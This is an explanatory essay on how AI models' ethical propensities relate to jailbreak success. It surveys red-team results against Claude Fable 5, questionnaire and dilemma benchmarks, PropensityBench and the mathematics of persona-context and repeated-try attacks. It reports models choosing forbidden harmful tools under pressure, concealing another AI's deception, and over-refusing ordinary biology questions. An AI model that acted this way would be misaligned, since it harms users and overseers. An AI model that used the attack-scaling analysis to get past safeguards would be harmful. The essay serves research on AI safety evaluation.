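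Anthropic set its classifier thresholds much more cautiously for Fable 5 because the model was unusually capable at hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch in June, and the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. That average doesn't show how often they triggered for people who work in the affected fields. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that one journalist triggered them by asking "What is protein?" *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes testers who saw refusals on nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity, and on about 35% of the tasks in a test of long agent work. An August update from Anthropic cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%.

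Anthropic added another classifier after a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. This is a good result against a known attack, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block an unknown one.

Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. Another outside firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others.

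Jailbreaks range from those that unlock one minor answer to those that unlock almost everything, so Anthropic has proposed a shared scale for their severity. It is based on how far a jailbreak extends what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has found no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 that it rates as critical.

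### When longer reasoning helps

Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice something it missed at first, but it doesn't always prevent jailbreaks. When Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the medical-ethics attacks, its reasoning often included doubts about whether the user really held the job they claimed. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers, but it failed in every scenario. Fable 5.1 always reasons, yet it was the most vulnerable to persuasion of the three models Franco tested.

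Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, argue that reasoning has two opposite effects. They define the harmfulness of a response T as a sum over the topics it covers:

H(T) = f(P₁)h(P₁) + f(P₂)h(P₂) + ... + f(Pₖ)h(Pₖ).

The expected harm from an attack depends on how often the model mistakes dangerous content for safe content, and on how detailed its response is when it does. Reasoning makes these mistakes less frequent but the responses more detailed. Suppose reasoning cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 8%. Expected harm falls by a fifth if successful responses become twice as detailed (from 20 to 16, on an arbitrary scale), but rises by a fifth, to 24, if they become three times as detailed.

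Lu and colleagues prove that reasoning reduces the share of dangerous content that a model mistakes for safe, but their assumptions are close to the conclusion. They assume that each pass of reasoning removes a larger proportion of the dangerous content than of the safe content from what the model is willing to write. This is reasonable for a well-trained model, but it is also what most needs testing.

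In experiments by Lu and colleagues, most existing attacks failed against the reasoning models o1, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. Their own attack, designed to keep the content looking innocent, got answers nearly 100% of the time, and the responses were more harmful and specific than those from earlier attacks. All three models are now old, so the success rate may not apply to current ones.

Longer reasoning therefore helps most when the request contains evidence of harm that the model could notice on a second look. It helps much less when the model has accepted a false premise that it can't check, such as the spammer's claim that his recipients were former users, because the model then uses the extra reasoning to improve its plan for what it believes is a legitimate business.

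### A model's ASR and a product's ASR

People who use Claude or ChatGPT deal with a product, which consists of a model, a system prompt and several filters. If the filters check what the model writes, then

product ASR = model ASR × share of harmful responses that the filters miss.

Suppose 40% of attacks get a harmful response from a company's model, and its filters miss 1% of those responses. The product's attack success rate (ASR) is 0.4%. If only 5% of attacks get a harmful response from another company's model, but its filters miss 20% of those responses, its product's ASR is 1%. The first product is safer for the public, although its model is eight times as likely to write something harmful when attacked.

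Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, including in the latest version, which the company presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can use Mythos with looser ones. An attacker asking for malicious software should succeed much less often against Fable. Any difference in their attack success rates would come from the safeguards, since the two share the model's ethical propensities.

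A product's attack success rate (ASR) can include answers from a different model. When Fable 5's classifiers sent a request to Opus 4.8, a tester who recorded the reply was measuring Opus. Firms that test capabilities had this problem immediately. One of them, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the Opus answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. OpenAI's Astra refuses more readily when OpenAI has flagged the account as potentially high-risk, so a tester who sends thousands of harmful requests from one account may also measure that stricter behaviour.

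This makes some of Franco's results hard to interpret. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 gave no harmful answers about developing exploits, while Opus 4.8 had a harmful-answer rate of 21.9%. The Fable models may have learned to refuse such requests, or the cyber classifiers around them may have blocked the exchange. Franco could see only the returned text, and an empty reply looks the same in either case.

For a study of ethical propensities, the attack success rate of the model alone is the better measure, as in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which leave out the production safeguards. A system prompt instruction to avoid harm could change both a model's answers to an ethics questionnaire and its response to a jailbreak, so researchers should use the same system prompt, or none, for both tests.

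## How a model's ethical propensities are measured

To test whether a model's ethics predict its vulnerability to jailbreaks, researchers need a measure of ethics to compare with the attack success rate. They usually give the model a questionnaire about misconduct or have it choose between two actions in a written dilemma. Some newer tests give the model tools and record which ones it uses. A model can look strict on one of these tests and lax on another.

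### A questionnaire made for people

Zeng and colleagues began with the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, which psychologists developed for people. In *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) had respondents rate how likely they were to do risky things in five areas: money, health and safety, recreation, social life and ethics. Respondents could also rate how risky each activity seemed to them. Comparing the two sets of ratings helps distinguish people who accept a risk from people who don't see it.

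*A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) later introduced a shorter version for a wider range of ages, cultures and levels of education. The earlier version has 40 items and the shorter one has 30, according to the scale's website, *DOSPERT Scale*. Zeng and colleagues used a 50-item version, with ten items for each area, and asked only about likelihood. Each model rated each item from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 5 ("extremely likely"), and the researchers reported the total as a percentage of the maximum, 250.

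The overall scores ranged from 38.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. They were fairly repeatable. When the researchers tested six of the models five times each, no model's scores had a standard deviation above 2.3 points. But they used the same prompt throughout, so this doesn't show whether rewording it would change the scores.

The twelve models scored almost the same on the ten ethical items. A model that gives every item the lowest rating gets 10 points out of 50, or 20%. Five models scored 20%: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, ERNIE 3.5 and Moonshot v1. Four more scored 22%, meaning they rated one item 2 instead of 1. Vicuna 7B had the highest score, 28%, or 14 points, which is only four points above the minimum.

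Mistral 7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the same score, although a version of Mistral 7B answered 68 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests in tests by Luo and colleagues. Either the two models have the same ethical propensities, or the items are too easy to show the difference, which psychologists call a floor effect.

### The 106-item ethical scale

Zeng and colleagues also thought ten items were too few, and they used language models to help write a longer questionnaire, the Ethical Decision-Making Risk Attitude Scale (EDRAS). It has 106 short statements: 41 describe dishonesty for personal gain, 30 describe breaking traffic, school or work rules, 21 describe offending or harming other people, 9 describe disregard for public spaces and 5 describe infidelity. The statements range from minor to severe misconduct, and Zeng and colleagues tried to word them neutrally.

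Some statements are near-duplicates, included to check whether a model answers consistently. One is about "taking" office supplies home and another is about "stealing" them. This is a weak check, because "stealing" implies wrongdoing and a model could reasonably answer the two differently.

A model rates each statement from 1 to 7, so the highest possible total is 106 × 7 = 742. If r₁ to r₁₀₆ are the ratings,

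EDRAS score = 100 × (r₁ + r₂ + ... + r₁₀₆) / 742.

The lowest possible total is 106, which gives a score of 14.29 rather than zero. The table shows the 2024 results beside the same models' scores on the ten ethical DOSPERT items. The last column converts each EDRAS score back into an average rating.

| Model | Ethical DOSPERT items (minimum 20) | EDRAS (minimum 14.29) | Average EDRAS rating, 1 to 7 |
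|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | Refused | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 16.17 | 1.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 | 20.08 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22 | 22.24 | 1.56 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 20 | 31.81 | 2.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 36.25 | 2.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 37.06 | 2.59 |
| GLM-4 9B | 22 | 39.08 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna 7B | 28 | 43.13 | 3.02 |

EDRAS, the longer scale, shows differences between models that the ten DOSPERT items miss. GPT-4 Turbo and GLM-4 tie on DOSPERT, but GLM-4's EDRAS score is more than twice GPT-4 Turbo's. ERNIE 3.5 has the minimum score on DOSPERT but is in the middle on EDRAS. Even Vicuna's average score of 3.02 is on the "unlikely" side of the midpoint, 4.

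Zeng and colleagues found that the small open models were the most permissive and suggested a link between a model's size and its ethical safeguards. But these models also came from different developers, who probably did different amounts of safety training. All of them are now out of date, so the scores are mainly useful for showing what the method can and can't detect.

Another problem is that every statement counts equally. Suppose a model gives a 7 to all nine statements about public spaces, such as stepping on bus seats, and a 1 to everything else. Its ratings total 160, which gives a score of 21.6. A model that gives a 7 to nine kinds of fraud and a 1 to everything else gets the same score, and both look stricter than GPT-4o mini. Only the second should concern a company that uses it for bookkeeping. Separate scores for each category, or weights for severity, would distinguish the two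 models.

### When a model declines to answer

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to complete EDRAS, although it had answered the ethical items on DOSPERT. Zeng and colleagues suggest that humans might also take offence at the EDRAS questions, and that internal safety mechanisms may have limited the model's responses. The refusal could reflect disapproval of the conduct described, but it could equally be an over-refusal triggered by a long list of misdeeds, or a reluctance to answer questions that assume the model rides the subway and has a spouse.

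Researchers have to decide what to do with the missing ratings. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) faced the same problem in *AI as Decision-Maker*, where they measured how 50 language models handle financial risk. When they asked models directly whether they were risk-averse, they recorded refusals as a separate category. In a betting task, where refusals were rare, they replaced each refusal with the model's own average answer.

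Replacing refusals with a model's average rating is reasonable if the model refuses at random, but less reasonable on an ethics questionnaire, where it is more likely to refuse the most serious items. Suppose a model rates 80 of the EDRAS statements at 2 and refuses to rate the 26 worst ones. Filling the gaps with its average gives a score of 28.6, but filling them with 1s gives 25.1. Using the average amounts to assuming that the model is no stricter about serious wrongdoing than about petty misconduct.

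Counting every refusal as the strictest possible answer raises the scores of models that over-refuse, and over-refusal also makes a model look robust to jailbreaks. It would be safer to report refusals separately and check whether the results change without them.

### Stated and revealed propensities

EDRAS measures stated propensities, which are a model's answers when asked directly what it would do. Revealed propensities are those shown by its choices in concrete situations. A model might rate itself as extremely unlikely to lie and still choose to lie in a dilemma where there is a good reason to.

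*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues, a test of revealed propensities. The researchers started with 1,040 yes-or-no questions about how an AI would behave. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each one into ten detailed dilemmas, then sampled 3,000 of these. In one, an AI finds that another AI has been manipulating its test results. Reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The tested model has to decide whether to hide the deception.

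Claude 3.5 Sonnet also identified the values that supported each action and sorted them into 16 classes, such as truthfulness, privacy and care. The researchers drew these classes from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated the match between values and actions at 4.25 out of 5 on average.

Each choice then counts as a contest between values. If the model reports the deception, truthfulness beats protection of the patients. From many such contests the researchers calculate an Elo rating for each value, as chess federations do for players. In the usual version of the system, the probability that value A beats value B is

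P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A value rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

Chiu and colleagues tested more than 20 models. The leading models all ranked privacy first or second among the values tested, and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th and 11th for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When told to grade only the technique of a student's essay that contained a hidden cry for help, Gemini and DeepSeek alerted a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not. Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed how it ranked the values.

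To get stated rankings, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two named values mattered more. They used every pair of values in both orders and five wordings, for 1,200 questions in all. They compared the stated and revealed rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Privacy ranked 14th of 16 in both models' stated rankings and first in their revealed rankings.

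With only 16 values, a correlation between stated and revealed rankings has to be beyond about ±0.5 before we can rule out chance, so the negative correlations don't show that models choose the opposite of what they state. The safer reading is that the stated rankings are almost no use for predicting the revealed ones. The models did seem to understand the questions, because adding definitions of the values barely changed their answers.

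Part of the gap may come from the dilemmas. Every dilemma includes stakes that a bare question about privacy and truthfulness leaves out. If the privacy violations in the dilemmas tend to be serious, even a model that gives privacy only moderate weight will often favor it. That would also help explain why all the leading models ranked privacy so high.

The revealed rankings were somewhat more consistent than the stated ones. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for its choices across five settings, such as healthcare, and 0.550 for its stated preferences across five wordings. GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since one measures consistency across settings and the other across wordings of the question.

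LitmusValues also measures something different from EDRAS. Elo ratings are relative, so a value can only rise if others fall. A model's ratings show whether it puts truthfulness above care, but they can't show whether it is laxer than another model about everything. A high rating for an admirable value also isn't always reassuring, because actions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet associated with care were 1.69 times as likely as other actions to involve deception and 1.98 times as likely to violate privacy. Actions associated with truthfulness, however, were only 0.22 times as likely as other actions to involve power-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the values and the risks, so some of these links may reflect how it uses the words. Chiu and colleagues also found that some of the ratings correlate with scores on HarmBench.

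### Steering answers and behaviour separately

Questionnaires and tasks use different prompts, so a gap between a model's answers and its behaviour might come from the prompts rather than the model. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out by changing the model's activations in the same way for both. They studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured stated risk-taking with DOSPERT and a general personality questionnaire, and behaviour with two gambling games from psychology. In these games, a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for growing rewards, but loses them if a bad card comes up or the balloon bursts.

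The researchers added directions to the activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, and compared the effects with those of random directions. Directions derived from descriptions of a person who takes risks clearly shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but clearly shifted behaviour in the games in none of another 40. The researchers could therefore make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without clearly changing how much risk it took in the games.

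By contrast, directions built from a model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had only a weak, inconsistent effect on the questionnaires. By combining the two sorts of direction, the researchers could push a model's answers one way and its behaviour the other.

This is good evidence that prompting doesn't fully explain the gap, at least in small models. It also casts doubt on revealed propensities, because a direction built from choices in one game kept just 7% of its effect in the other. The models may have had no general tendency to take risks, only separate habits for each game. If ethical choices work the same way, a model's conduct in one set of dilemmas may not predict its conduct elsewhere very well. The experiment didn't test this, since neither game involves doing anything wrong.

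### Choosing a harmful tool under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests how models act as agents in simulated workplaces, rather than which option they choose in a written dilemma. Its 5,874 tasks cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves or escape control. In each task, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one. It is told that either will finish the job, that the harmful tool is forbidden, and what damage that tool would do.

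Each time the agent uses the safe tool, the simulation returns an error with a note that the agent did nothing wrong. The agent then receives messages from increasingly senior people that put it under growing pressure, for example by mentioning a deadline or lost money. The test ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or the messages run out. The harmful tool takes no skill to use, so the result should depend on the agent's willingness rather than its ability.

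Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest propensity score, 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest of the four models the researchers highlighted. The tools' names greatly affected the scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a bland one, although the tool's function and the warnings were the same. The model seems to have responded partly to the name, much as a safety-trained model may refuse a request because it resembles those in its training data. Sehwag and colleagues also found a sharp difference between models' stated knowledge of the safety rules and their behavior.

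These scores don't measure how often an agent would misbehave at work, where the permitted tool usually functions. An agent that has met the same error many times may also suspect that it is being tested. If ethical propensity means what a model tends to do when nobody is attacking it, a study of jailbreaks should use the score from before any pressure is applied. A manager who keeps insisting on a forbidden shortcut is acting much like a persuasion attacker, so the score under pressure partly measures vulnerability to attack, and correlating it with an attack success rate would partly mean correlating vulnerability with itself.

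### Stability and the effect of training

A propensity is worth measuring only if it persists across situations. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 100 people. The participants steered a drone through wind, decided how urgently patients needed care and invested money. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive.

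The researchers then estimated the decision each participant would make at every level of perceived danger and averaged these estimates into a score from 1 to 5. This method separates a model that misjudges a danger from one that recognises it and goes ahead anyway. A similar distinction would help in ethics, where a model may falsify a record because it tolerates fraud or because it hasn't recognised the record as false. Zeng and colleagues could have tried to draw this distinction by asking models to rate each act's seriousness as well as its likelihood.

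Five of the six models kept the same order of caution across all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive model with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues treat it as an isolated case, but excluding it removes a sixth of the sample. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two rankings, which could easily be due to chance.

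The models' scores also covered a much narrower range than the people's scores. This makes any link with vulnerability harder to detect, because measurement error can easily hide small differences between models. The floor effect on DOSPERT creates the same difficulty.

Alignment training may be one reason for the narrow range. Ouyang and colleagues retrained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers and then repeated their financial tests. For each 10% rise in a model's ethics score, its appetite for risk fell by 2% to 8%. The retrained models stayed more cautious even when the prompt told them to be bold.

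The effect seems weaker in the other direction. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained models to prefer riskier or safer lotteries and then tested them with DOSPERT. The financial scores changed most, and the ethical scores changed relatively little. A model's willingness to gamble is therefore distinct from its willingness to do wrong, although training on ethics may make it more cautious about both.

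A low score on an ethical risk scale could come from general caution. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) deals with this by defining "ethical risk" narrowly, as willingness to cross lines of honesty, trust, confidentiality or ownership for some benefit. The definition excludes high scores that come from thrill-seeking, financial risk appetite or ignorance of the rule, and low scores that come from fear of punishment or concern for one's image. These distinctions are sensible, but EDRAS can't measure them because it uses a single likelihood rating for each act.

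### The case for and against human scales

In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review attempts to apply psychological tests to language models. They argue that researchers can use these tests without assuming that a model has feelings or a character. They treat a trait as a regular pattern in a model's outputs and judge it by whether it is consistent and useful.

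There is some evidence that questionnaires can measure a model's ethical propensities. Several models show high internal consistency on multiple-choice personality tests, meaning that they give similar answers to related questions, and larger models with more post-training tend to be more reliable. In some of the studies that Ye and colleagues review, measurements of models' values also predicted their safety scores. Questionnaires are also easy to score and repeat.

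A model's answers can be highly consistent because of a response habit rather than its ethical propensities. Some models favour high or low ratings regardless of the item, and others agree with both a statement and its opposite. Test designers usually catch this by including reverse-worded items, but every statement in EDRAS describes misconduct, so a model that habitually chooses low numbers would look highly ethical.

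Small changes in a test's wording, option order or language can also change the answers. Ye and colleagues describe a case in which researchers corrected for models' preference for the option labelled "A" in a political survey, and the answers then looked random. Asking a model to play a role shifts its scores too.

Models also tend to give socially acceptable answers, as people do. They report more agreeable personalities than their other behaviour suggests, and tend to report less admirable values only when the question is indirect. DOSPERT has been public for more than twenty years, so many models' training data probably includes its items and discussions of what the answers mean.

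The most basic objection is that the items may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. When people take personality tests, their answers to different items tend to vary together in known patterns, which psychologists use to justify treating a group of items as measures of one trait. Several studies found that models' answers don't follow the same patterns. It is also unclear what a model's rating for driving after drinking refers to, since a model can't drink or drive. The model may be predicting how a typical person would answer, or how a well-behaved assistant should.

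These objections are serious for anyone who wants to know a model's ethical propensities. They matter less to someone who only wants an early warning of harmful output, since a questionnaire can predict that output even if nobody knows exactly which trait it measures. To be useful, the scores would still have to predict harmful output that a simpler measure, such as the refusal rate on plain harmful requests, does not.

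Researchers could avoid many of the problems by making the test more like what models do in use. Some have already rewritten questionnaire items as requests for advice. Instead of asking the bookkeeping model "How likely are you to falsify an invoice?", they could give it a set of accounts that balance only if it falsifies one. They could even have a user ask it for a false invoice, but that would measure harmful output itself, and a correlation with harmful output under attack would no longer be much evidence about ethics.

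## How a small propensity can become a successful attack

A model that almost never helps with fraud in ordinary use may still help reliably under attack. An attacker can add text that makes the bad behaviour more likely, or repeat a request until the model complies by chance. Fairly simple mathematics describes both methods and gives a more precise meaning to the suggestion that ethical propensities matter "especially" under attack.

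### Context as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. For the bookkeeping model, one component would write like an honest accountant and the other like a crooked one. The bad component has weight a, which is roughly the model's propensity to behave badly with no prompt, and the good one has weight 1 − a. The model needn't contain two separate parts for this to work. We can sort the many sources of its training text into a well-behaved group and a badly behaved group, and treat each group as a component.

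A prompt changes the weights. If a crooked accountant would be more likely than an honest one to have written the text so far, the crooked component should count for more when the model predicts what comes next. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the bad component = a / (1 − a) × P(text | bad) / P(text | good).

Suppose each sentence of the prompt is e^b times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. Every sentence then multiplies the odds by e^b, so

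odds after n sentences = a / (1 − a) × e^(bn).

The odds are even when n = ln((1 − a) / a) / b. If b is 0.5, each sentence is about 1.65 times as likely to come from the bad component. The table shows the bad component's weight in two models as the prompt gets longer.

| Sentences in the prompt | Model with a = 0.01 | Model with a = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 9 | 48% | 0.009% |
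| 18 | 99% | 0.8% |
| 28 | Over 99.9% | 55% |
| 40 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

In ordinary use, the second model misbehaves 10,000 times less often than the first, but an attacker needs only about three times as much text to reach even odds (28 sentences instead of 9). The required length depends on the logarithm of the propensity a, so each tenfold cut in a adds the same amount of text, about 4.6 sentences when b is 0.5.

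Wolf and colleagues prove a version of this for prompts that push the model's behaviour almost all the way to that of the bad component. If ε is the remaining gap, a prompt of this length is enough:

n = (ln(1/a) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / b.

Some prompt will therefore bring out the bad behaviour as long as a is above zero. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it cannot prevent this.

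In this theory, a system prompt that encourages good behaviour counts as evidence for the good component, so the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. The model's refusals also count as evidence for the good component, so an attacker who provokes several needs more text. This may be one reason gradual escalation works, since it starts with messages that the model has no reason to refuse.

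### How well the argument fits real models

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The bad component has to stay bad whatever text comes before it, and the two components have to remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets. The attacker also has to find text that strongly favours the bad component, and nobody can extract that component from a real model to see what it would write.

Wolf and colleagues therefore used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they retrained to behave badly. They then gave the original model text written by the copy. They studied disagreeableness and hostility to immigration rather than help with crimes. They estimated b at 5 to 20, far above the 0.5 in the table, and a at about one in 66 million to one in 10 trillion. They predicted that the model would become disagreeable after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. If b is 20,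 making the behaviour 10,000 times rarer would force an attacker to add only about half a sentence. Text that people write themselves may be weaker evidence than text from a model retrained for the purpose, so these values of b could be too high for most real attacks.

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may also raise b. The estimate of b was about five times as high for the chat model as for the base model. A possible explanation is that a well-trained model's good component hardly ever produces a bad sentence, so a bad sentence is strong evidence for the bad component. Suppose training cuts a from 0.01 to 0.000001 but raises b from 0.5 to 2.5. The model then behaves better in ordinary use, but an attacker needs only about 6 sentences, instead of 9, to make it misbehave.

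*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour. Post-training had lowered the initial probability of the behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back. The researchers conclude that post-training mostly changes this initial probability, not how readily the model learns from the examples. If so, b stays about the same, which is less worrying than a rise but still leaves only logarithmic protection. Formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about as well, so the researchers do not claim that language models follow Bayes' rule.

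In practice, later examples seem to add less than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, replace the steady growth in the formula above with

ln(odds after N examples) = ln(a / (1 − a)) + c × N^(1 − d),

where c and d are constants that they estimate for each behaviour. If d is 0, every example counts equally, and if it is between 0 and 1, each one counts for less than the last. This makes a low propensity more valuable. With d at 0.5, cutting a from 0.01 to 0.000001 would force the attacker to use about nine times as many examples, not three. That is still a small return on a 10,000-fold improvement.

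Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on open models by asking the models whether they would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. Each prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers that fit the persona. They also changed the starting odds directly by adding a direction for the persona to the model's activations. The model needed fewer examples to adopt the persona when pushed towards it, and more when pushed away. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual answers at strengths of push that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

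This is good evidence that a model's starting tendency affects how much context it takes to bring out a behaviour. But the tendency and the behaviour here were both answering yes-or-no questions as a certain persona would, so the experiment doesn't show that a tendency to approve of cheating affects how much context it takes to get help with a cyberattack.

### When propensity may not matter

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, offer a rival explanation for jailbreaks, based on a strong form of mismatched generalisation. They argue that on inputs unlike those in its safety training, a model behaves much as it did after pretraining. If they are right, a model's vulnerability depends on how much of the input space its safety training covered, and its propensities on ordinary prompts are weak evidence of how vulnerable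 it is.

Their proof largely assumes this, because the term for safety training disappears from their equations outside the covered region. But real safety training carries over to some unfamiliar inputs, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest, so a gradual decline in protection would be more realistic than a sharp boundary.

The two theories probably explain different attacks. The mixture argument fits personas and long runs of examples, where the prompt is evidence about what kind of text should follow. Coverage better explains ciphers and rare languages, since a request in Base64 is little evidence that a crooked accountant is writing. Neither theory explains why the spammer's false claim about his recipients worked, since an honest accountant who believed it might also have helped him.

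### Trying again

An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. Lowering p protects much better against repeated tries than against persuasive context. If p falls by a factor of ten, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. A developer can also notice and block an account that sends thousands of harmful requests, whereas a long prompt arrives in a single message.

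A benchmark contains many requests, and p differs between them. The expected attack success rate (ASR) after k tries is therefore the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the requests, where pᵢ is the probability for request i. Two models with the same average p can have very different ASRs after many tries. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of answering any harmful request on each try, while model B always answers a tenth of them and never answers the rest. Both have an ASR of 10% with one try. After 50 tries, A's is 99.5% and B's is still 10%.

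A real case lies between these extremes. In *Moral Combat*, Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy (2026) tested an automated attack that presents harmful requests as serving a moral cause. On 50 requests from AdvBench, the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1 66% of the time with one try, 86% with three and 92% with five. If every request had the same p of 0.66, the rate after five tries would have been 99.5%.

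The results for individual requests show why it was lower. Over the five tries, 17 requests succeeded every time, 4 never did and 29 had mixed results. If every request had the same p of 0.66, we would expect only about 6 to succeed every time and probably none to fail every time. Some requests were much easier than others, and repeating a request helps little if it already succeeds or hardly ever does.

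These rates reflect the combined output of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. In the last step of the attack, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the final answer from the material GPT-4.1 had produced, and any final answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a success. GPT-4.1's own replies to the reworded requests scored an average of 5.7 out of 10 for how fully they met the original request, where 7 or more meant a complete answer. Some of the variation between tries may also have come from DeepSeek-R1.

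Repeated attempts can hide differences between models. Khorramrouz and colleagues tested five models, of which DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most vulnerable. With one try, its attack success rate was 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. After five tries, the gap was 8 points because DeepSeek-V3.1 had already reached 100%. A study that gives the attacker many tries could therefore miss a link between ethical propensities and vulnerability because nearly every model fails.

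More tries can even change which model looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen 2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, and Olmo 3 7B went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen with few samples, but less safe after about 1,000.

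Judge errors could account for part of this rise. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of counting as a success after 10,000 samples. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge wrongly flagged Olmo's responses less often than that, but a judge's accuracy can vary between models.

### Predicting success from fewer tries

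How quickly the average failure rate falls over many tries depends on how many requests have a very small p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For any one request, the chance that all k tries fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. But the easy requests soon succeed, and those that remain are increasingly the ones with a tiny p. If there are enough of these, the average failure rate falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−s) for some constant s. Llama 3 8B was an exception in their data because every request succeeded within the allowed number of tries, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the attack down.

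Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to extrapolate. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate s from a modest number of tries. They then calculate

ASR after N tries = 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n / N)^s.

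If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 tries each and s is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% success within 1,000 tries. In tests, predictions for 1,000 tries made from the results of 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Each estimate of s applies only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also notes that some researchers have reported a switch from this pattern to exponential growth, which would make long extrapolations inaccurate.

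### Forecasting rare outputs

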